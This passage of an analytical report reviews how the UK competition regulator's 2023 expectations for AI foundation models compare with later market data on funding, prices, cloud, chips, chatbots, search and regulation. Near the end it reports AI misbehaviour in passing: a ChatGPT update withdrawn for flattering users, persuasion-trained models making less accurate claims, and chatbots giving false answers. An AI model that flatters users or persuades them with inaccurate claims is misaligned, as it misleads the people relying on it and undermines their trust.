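| Cohere | $425 million | Reached a valuation of about $7 billion in September 2025, selling to businesses |
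| Adept | $415 million | Lost its chief executive and other founders to Amazon in June 2024, and licensed its technology to Amazon |
| Stability AI | $89 million | Lost its founder in March 2024; new investors rescued it three months later |

Inflection had raised as much as Anthropic, so money alone did not determine which start-ups lasted. A good model wasn't enough either. In April 2024 the CMA cited Adept's claim that its Fuyu-Heavy was the third most capable model for handling both text and images, and less than three months later Amazon had hired Adept's founders. The CMA was right that start-ups could get funding in 2023, but their funding turned out to be weak evidence of how many would still be competing for the lead a few years later.

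### Prices and open-weight models

AI prices fell steeply, which suggests that three firms could not charge what they liked. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the lowest price for a model matching GPT-3.5's performance on the MMLU test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

That level of performance was already old by 2024, and customers who always want the newest model have saved less. Kharazian estimated that the average price per token fell 21% in a month in autumn 2026, but an average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is about 3.5% of its third-quarter sales.

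It is also unclear how long customers will keep benefiting from low prices, because some of those prices depend on rich companies' willingness to lose money. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, so its investors are paying for part of what customers get. PitchBook thinks Meta sells its Muse Spark model near or below cost because it makes its money from advertising and wants models to become a cheap commodity. PitchBook also warns that a cheap model can cost more per finished task if people have to correct it more often.

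Open-weight models are one reason prices fell, since any cloud company can run one and undercut the original developer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. By October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months, using a different measure. Judged by capability, open models have fairly clearly remained a key part of the market, which was uncertain in 2023.

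Tully and colleagues estimated that open-weight models made up 11% of business use in 2025, down from 19% the year before, and attributed the fall to the lack of progress in Meta's Llama. Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek were gaining users among start-ups and independent developers but made up only 1% of business use. These shares may understate the models' influence. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-facing features, and Cursor, which sells a popular coding tool, built an in-house model on it. A customer that could credibly do the same is in a stronger position when negotiating with OpenAI.

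The CMA's fear that a firm might open its models and later close them was also reasonable. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026. By then, rich Chinese developers had largely taken over Meta's role of giving away strong pre-trained models, a shift the CMA does not seem to have anticipated.

### Data and model size

Google did not lead in sales to businesses, despite the data advantage the CMA feared it would have from assets such as YouTube and a web index. It sold less to them than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had neither asset in 2023, according to Menlo's figures. Researchers who had expected developers to exhaust high-quality public text by about 2026 later moved their central estimate to 2028.

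Copyright made data more expensive but did not close the market. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books in its collection, as much as it had raised in total by the time of the CMA's first report. That November, Getty lost most of its UK case against Stability AI. It had already dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. So far, developers have not needed to own proprietary data, but they may need enough money to pay very large legal bills.

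The importance of model size has become harder to assess because the leading developers stopped publishing parameter counts. Many developers also adopted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters in use by the number of training tokens gives about six times the computation of Meta's 2023 LLaMA. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, compared with the $4 million that the CMA quoted for LLaMA. DeepSeek's figure excludes staff and earlier experiments, but it suggests that a follower could complete the final training run for a large model for far less than $100 million.

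Leading the market still takes a great deal of money. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Customers also still pay for the best models. In October 2026, 69.5% of the AI spending that Ramp tracked went to OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models. That may change as AI spreads beyond programming. Customer service teams' share of spending rose from 0.8% to 13.3% between June and October, and Kharazian expects them to choose cheaper, faster models. Their work is close to the CMA's example of sorting customer reviews, so its "good enough" argument may still prove right.

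### Cloud computing, chips and capital

Of the three layers, only cloud computing has good UK figures. The communications regulator Ofcom found that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70 to 80% of UK cloud infrastructure revenue in 2022, and Google had 5 to 10%. Ofcom then asked the CMA for a market investigation, which ended in July 2025. The CMA's inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had roughly 30 to 40% of UK customers' spending on basic infrastructure. The two measures don't match exactly, but there is no sign that the AI boom weakened the two companies' position in the UK market.

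The group also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching. The group concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms, which make some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds, harmed competition from Amazon and Google. This is much closer to a finding of foreclosure than anything in the partnership reviews, although it concerns ordinary business software, not AI models. The group imposed no remedies but recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon strategic market status, which the CMA planned to take up in early 2026.

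The two largest cloud providers lost a little worldwide market share between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon's share of cloud infrastructure spending fell from 32% to 29% and Microsoft's from 23% to 20%, while Google's rose from 11% to 13%.

But the leading developers still depend on these companies. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, and all three resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). That sum is about 30% of Anthropic's commitments. Compute is still scarce enough that Anthropic pays "significantly more" for short-term supply than under its long contracts, which was the main reason it gave for its third-quarter operating loss. Smaller developers without long contracts presumably fare worse, a problem some of the CMA's stakeholders complained about in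 2023.

Nvidia's data centre sales rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025. AMD, its main rival in selling AI chips on the open market, sold a little over $5 billion of them in 2024. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) rose from 57% to 75% over the same two years, which suggests that its customers could not easily switch to another supplier.

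The more serious challenge to Nvidia has come from chips designed by cloud companies. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, and Amazon built a huge computing cluster for Anthropic with its own Trainium chips. This gives Nvidia some competition, but Google and Amazon already rent out computers, sell models and own part of Anthropic. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to a cloud company's becomes more dependent on that company.

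Almost no other company can now match the capital spending of the largest technology companies. Alphabet's rose from $32 billion in 2023 to $91 billion in 2025, and Meta's from $28 billion to $72 billion, though not all of this was for AI. By comparison, the six start-ups in the CMA's table had raised about $15 billion between them since they were founded.

### The forecasts that the CMA quoted

The CMA's 2023 report quoted several market forecasts from consultancies. Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would have conversational AI built in by 2024, and that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025. Neither prediction is easy to check, because nobody keeps a full count of business applications or of the world's data.

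Boston Consulting Group expected the "total addressable market" for generative AI to grow from $18 billion in 2023 to $121 billion in 2027. At a steady rate of about 61% a year, the market would reach $47 billion in 2025. Menlo estimates that businesses actually spent $1.7 billion in 2023 and $37 billion in 2025, roughly a 22-fold rise. The 2023 figures differ by a factor of ten, so the two firms can't be measuring the same thing. An addressable market is what customers might spend if every suitable buyer bought. Menlo counted only business spending, and left out chips and the cost of running models on cloud services.

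Even so, Boston Consulting Group's number now looks low. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, not counting Google or anyone else. Growth may not continue at that pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

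## Consumer chatbots: market shares, default access and consumer protection

Business spending is a poor guide to what the public uses, because most people encounter AI as a free chatbot or as a summary above their search results. In 2023 the CMA thought that whether competition worked for these users would depend on how easily they could switch, whether they could take their data with them, whether they preferred AI that came with products they already had, whether suppliers had reason to shut out rivals, and how much a service improved by learning from its users.

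Such learning matters most in search, where an answer that helps one person will probably help others who ask the same thing. The CMA also knew that people tend to stick with defaults, yet ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history without being a default. The CMA could not say whether this tendency would matter more than people's willingness to seek out a chatbot themselves.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

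OpenAI had no phone, browser or office suite to put ChatGPT in. It reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Google, which can promote Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, reported 650 million monthly users that October, and Microsoft reported 150 million across all its Copilot products. ChatGPT's lead was bigger than these numbers suggest, because a weekly count usually misses someone who opens a chatbot only once a month.

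ChatGPT's lead has been shrinking. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that its share of worldwide visits to chatbot sites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to 65% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 6% to just over 21%. Copilot had about 1%. On these figures the HHI fell from about 7,600 to 4,700, so the consumer market is still far more concentrated than the business market. OpenAI's revenue stalled in autumn 2026, which could be because it kept losing users to Gemini or because business customers moved to Anthropic.

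British figures are patchier, and they measure ChatGPT's popularity rather than its market share. Ofcom found in 2023 that 31% of online adults had tried generative AI and 23% had used ChatGPT. It later counted 1.8 billion UK visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same months of 2024.

Copilot is harder to reconcile with the view that distribution decides everything. It had OpenAI's models and a place in Windows, yet few people visited its website. However, website visits leave out anyone who uses Copilot inside Word or Gemini through a button on their phone, so they undercount use of the products that benefit from an incumbent's platform.

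Gemini's rise fits the CMA's theory better, but doesn't prove that default access caused the growth. Over the same period, Google's models improved a great deal, its image editor became a craze in the late summer of 2025, and it gave many students free subscriptions. ChatGPT had the advantage of being first. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly give similar people different defaults.

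Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment on web search with American desktop users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them wanted to keep it. When they changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back. These results suggest that defaults work mostly through inattention, and that people underrate products they haven't tried. If chatbots are similar, a pre-installed assistant has a real advantage, though many people have already tried the main alternative, ChatGPT, because of its head start.

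### Switching and shutting out rivals

Switching chatbots is easy for people who only ask one-off questions. It became harder for regular users in April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a person's past conversations. By spring 2026 Anthropic and Google were offering tools to import what a rival chatbot had stored about a user, although an imported summary contains much less than the full history. Competition had produced some of the portability that the CMA wanted, without any rule requiring it.

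The CMA had also worried about plug-ins, which let a company such as Expedia offer its service inside ChatGPT. It feared that the chatbot with the most plug-ins would attract the most users, who would attract more plug-ins, until it became something like an app store and could charge what it liked. OpenAI dropped plug-ins in 2024 but brought the idea back in October 2025 as apps inside ChatGPT. By then OpenAI and Google had adopted an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside services. This lets a company reuse much of its work across several chatbots, which makes it less likely that one of them will take the whole market.

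Meta has come closest to the foreclosure the CMA described. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's terms to ban rival general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, and ChatGPT and Copilot left. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses to talk to their customers. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. ChatGPT survived losing WhatsApp, but the loss would hurt a new chatbot with no established audience more.

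### Online search

In its first case study, the CMA examined whether chatbots would replace search engines or strengthen the leading one. One stakeholder thought disrupting Google might "take a long time" because of ChatGPT's errors. Another said Google's data and its control of default settings gave it advantages that rivals would remain unable to match. Neeva, a start-up with an AI search engine, had already left the market.

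Google still handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK in early 2026, according to SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK* (2026). Over 200,000 British firms had spent more than £10 billion on its search advertising in a year. However, the 90% figure excludes questions that people ask ChatGPT instead. In May 2025 an Apple executive testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time. Google replied that its total queries were still growing. Its search revenue was rising by 17% a year at the end of 2025.

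Both possibilities the CMA raised have partly come true. ChatGPT gave people another place to ask questions, and Google used AI to improve its existing search engine. Google brought AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to the UK in August 2024 and added AI Mode, a conversational version of search, a year later. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its new Siri assistant on Gemini, which puts Google's models on both iPhones and Android phones.

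The websites that supply the information in AI search summaries may lose the most. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Questions that trigger a summary may need fewer clicks anyway, so the summary probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

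### Office software

In the second case study, the CMA expected Microsoft and Google to use their existing customers and data to promote AI features, while start-ups such as Notion and Jasper tried to compete with AI writing tools. It said the effect would depend partly on how firms charged for AI. In January 2025 Google made Gemini a standard part of its business subscriptions and Microsoft added Copilot to its household plans, and both companies raised the prices of those plans.

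Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft that October, alleging that the company had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Bundling products this way raises take-up figures but makes it hard to tell how many people wanted the added product.

Far fewer customers took up an assistant when they had to pay for it separately. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for its workplace Copilot, or roughly one for every 30 of its approximately 450 million business subscriptions to Microsoft 365. Its position in office software had not yet given it a comparable position in AI assistants. But Microsoft 365 subscriptions show no sign of weakening, so there is little evidence that AI start-ups have disrupted the office software market.

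### The strategic market status decisions

The powers the CMA was waiting for in 2023 came into force in January 2025. By December 2026, it had designated two companies and proposed to designate a third.

| Company and activity | CMA decision | Where AI fits in | Rules so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: general search | Designation, 10 October 2025 | Covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant | Publisher and fair ranking requirements |
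| Apple and Google: mobile platforms | Designations, 22 October 2025 | Cover operating systems, app stores and browsers, on which rival assistants depend | Voluntary commitments |
| Microsoft: business software | Proposed designation, 16 October 2026 | The CMA plans to examine competition with Copilot | None yet |

A designation does not mean that the company has broken the law. The CMA accepted that chatbots were starting to compete with search, but did not expect them to end Google's power during the five-year designation. It left the Gemini assistant out of the designation but said it would keep that under review. An American court went further in September 2025, when it barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini as well as for its search engine.

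The first binding rule, on AI summaries, came on 3 June 2026. The CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of the fine-tuning of its models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and, under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), give them detailed figures on how people engage with their content in those features. Publishers had complained that they had too little choice over how Google used material they supplied for ordinary search. Now that they can withhold it from these AI uses, they are in a better position to ask for payment.

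The duty to offer these controls began on 3 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026), and Google has until March 2027 to finish all the changes. It is too early to say how many publishers will opt out. A single newspaper has little to gain from opting out if Google can summarise the same story from its competitors.

A second rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed two weeks later. It requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features, and to give notice of important changes. Both rules protect the businesses that appear in search, but neither requires AI summaries to be correct.

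Help for rival search services and chatbots has been slower. In June 2025 the CMA (2025) planned to make default choice screens a legal requirement and said they might include AI assistants. The following January it proposed them for Android phones and the Chrome browser, according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, objected that the proposed rules would do little to open up distribution or give competitors important data. The Bing experiment supports that criticism, since very few people switched when asked to choose, while changing the default or getting people to try a rival had a much larger effect.

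The CMA has taken a lighter approach to phones. In February 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google, according to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*. Both companies promised to be more open about how they review and rank apps, and Apple agreed to a process through which developers can request access to iPhone and iPad functions. A rival assistant needs such access to do what Siri does, but the commitment doesn't entitle developers to receive it.

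The Microsoft case follows from the cloud investigation that ended in 2025. The CMA could have started with Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses, but chose Microsoft's business software, which it says has over 15 million commercial users in the UK. AI was one of its reasons. SCL's *CMA to take action on business software and cloud services* reported that the CMA wanted companies to compete on equal terms while AI was reshaping competition in office software. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) urged the CMA to include the AI features inside Microsoft's products, because customers use the features and products as one system.

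The proposed designation covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office suites, security software and databases. According to *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026), the CMA wants to look further at whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other suppliers can compete fairly with Copilot. It must decide on the designation by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Any rules would follow that decision, more than three years after the CMA first used Copilot as an example.

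### False answers

Researchers have measured false answers better than any other consumer harm that the CMA named in 2023. That year, the CMA cited a test in which ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in response to about 11% of queries. It also cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of British people who had used generative AI wrongly believed that it was always factually correct.

In one of the largest later tests, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31% the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini had the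 most significant problems, in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and set a high standard for sourcing, so the 20% figure is more useful for consumers than the 45% figure.

In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? published a test closer to the CMA's concerns, in which it asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts gave the tools overall scores ranging from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. ChatGPT got 64%, and Google's AI Overviews got 70%. One question put the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, at £25,000, when it was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in too much.

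Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, so the 2025 error rates are probably too high for late 2026. Better models don't necessarily remove the danger. In 2023 the CMA noted OpenAI's warning that people check less carefully as a model becomes more truthful. Neither test measured how many people acted on a wrong answer or what they lost as a result, which is the harm consumer law is meant to prevent.

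### Advertising in chatbots

In 2023 the CMA knew of no company that used advertising to shape its model's answers, although Microsoft was exploring adverts in Bing's chatbot. Google started showing adverts with AI Overviews in the United States in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States, for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI puts the adverts below the answer, labels them as sponsored and says they do not influence what ChatGPT writes.

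The CMA was less worried about labelled adverts below an answer than about commercial incentives changing the answer itself, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 179 participants a chatbot with no adverts, one that worked adverts into its answers without a label, or one that labelled them. Participants struggled to spot the unlabelled adverts and rated those answers more highly, but found the adverts manipulative once they learned about them. The experiment shows that hidden advertising in chatbots could work, but there is no good evidence that a major chatbot does it.

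### Fake reviews and manipulation

The CMA feared that AI would make fake reviews cheaper and more convincing. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined nearly 30,000 Amazon reviews in 2025 and judged about 3% to be AI-written. An honest customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a review, and a fraudster can still write one by hand, so this is not a measure of how many were fake. It also does not show whether AI has increased the number of fake reviews. UK law has explicitly banned fake reviews since April 2025, however the writer produced them.

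The experimental evidence on manipulation is stronger, though mostly about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. A company could presumably train a model to sell things in the same way, but the study does not show that any company has done so or that people would spend more as a result.

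A more ordinary problem is that chatbots can flatter their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it had made the chatbot too agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate feedback. The CMA's theory was that learning from users would give the biggest services an advantage, but in this case it made the product worse.

### Redress and enforcement

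In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a simple case of the CMA's question about who is responsible for a misleading answer. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal ordered it to pay him.

The CMA took the same view in its March 2026 guidance on AI agents. A business is responsible for what its AI agent tells customers, much as it would be for what an employee tells them, even if another company supplied the agent. The position is therefore fairly clear for customers misled by a shop's or an airline's chatbot.

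The legal position is much less clear for someone who asks ChatGPT for general advice. The Consumer Rights Act's quality standards for digital content mostly apply when the consumer has paid, and most people use chatbots for free. Even a paying customer would have to argue that one wrong answer made the service substandard, even though the supplier warns that it makes mistakes.

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. It opened its first eight cases under these powers that November, over practices such as hidden fees and misleading countdown timers, and none of them was about a chatbot's answers.
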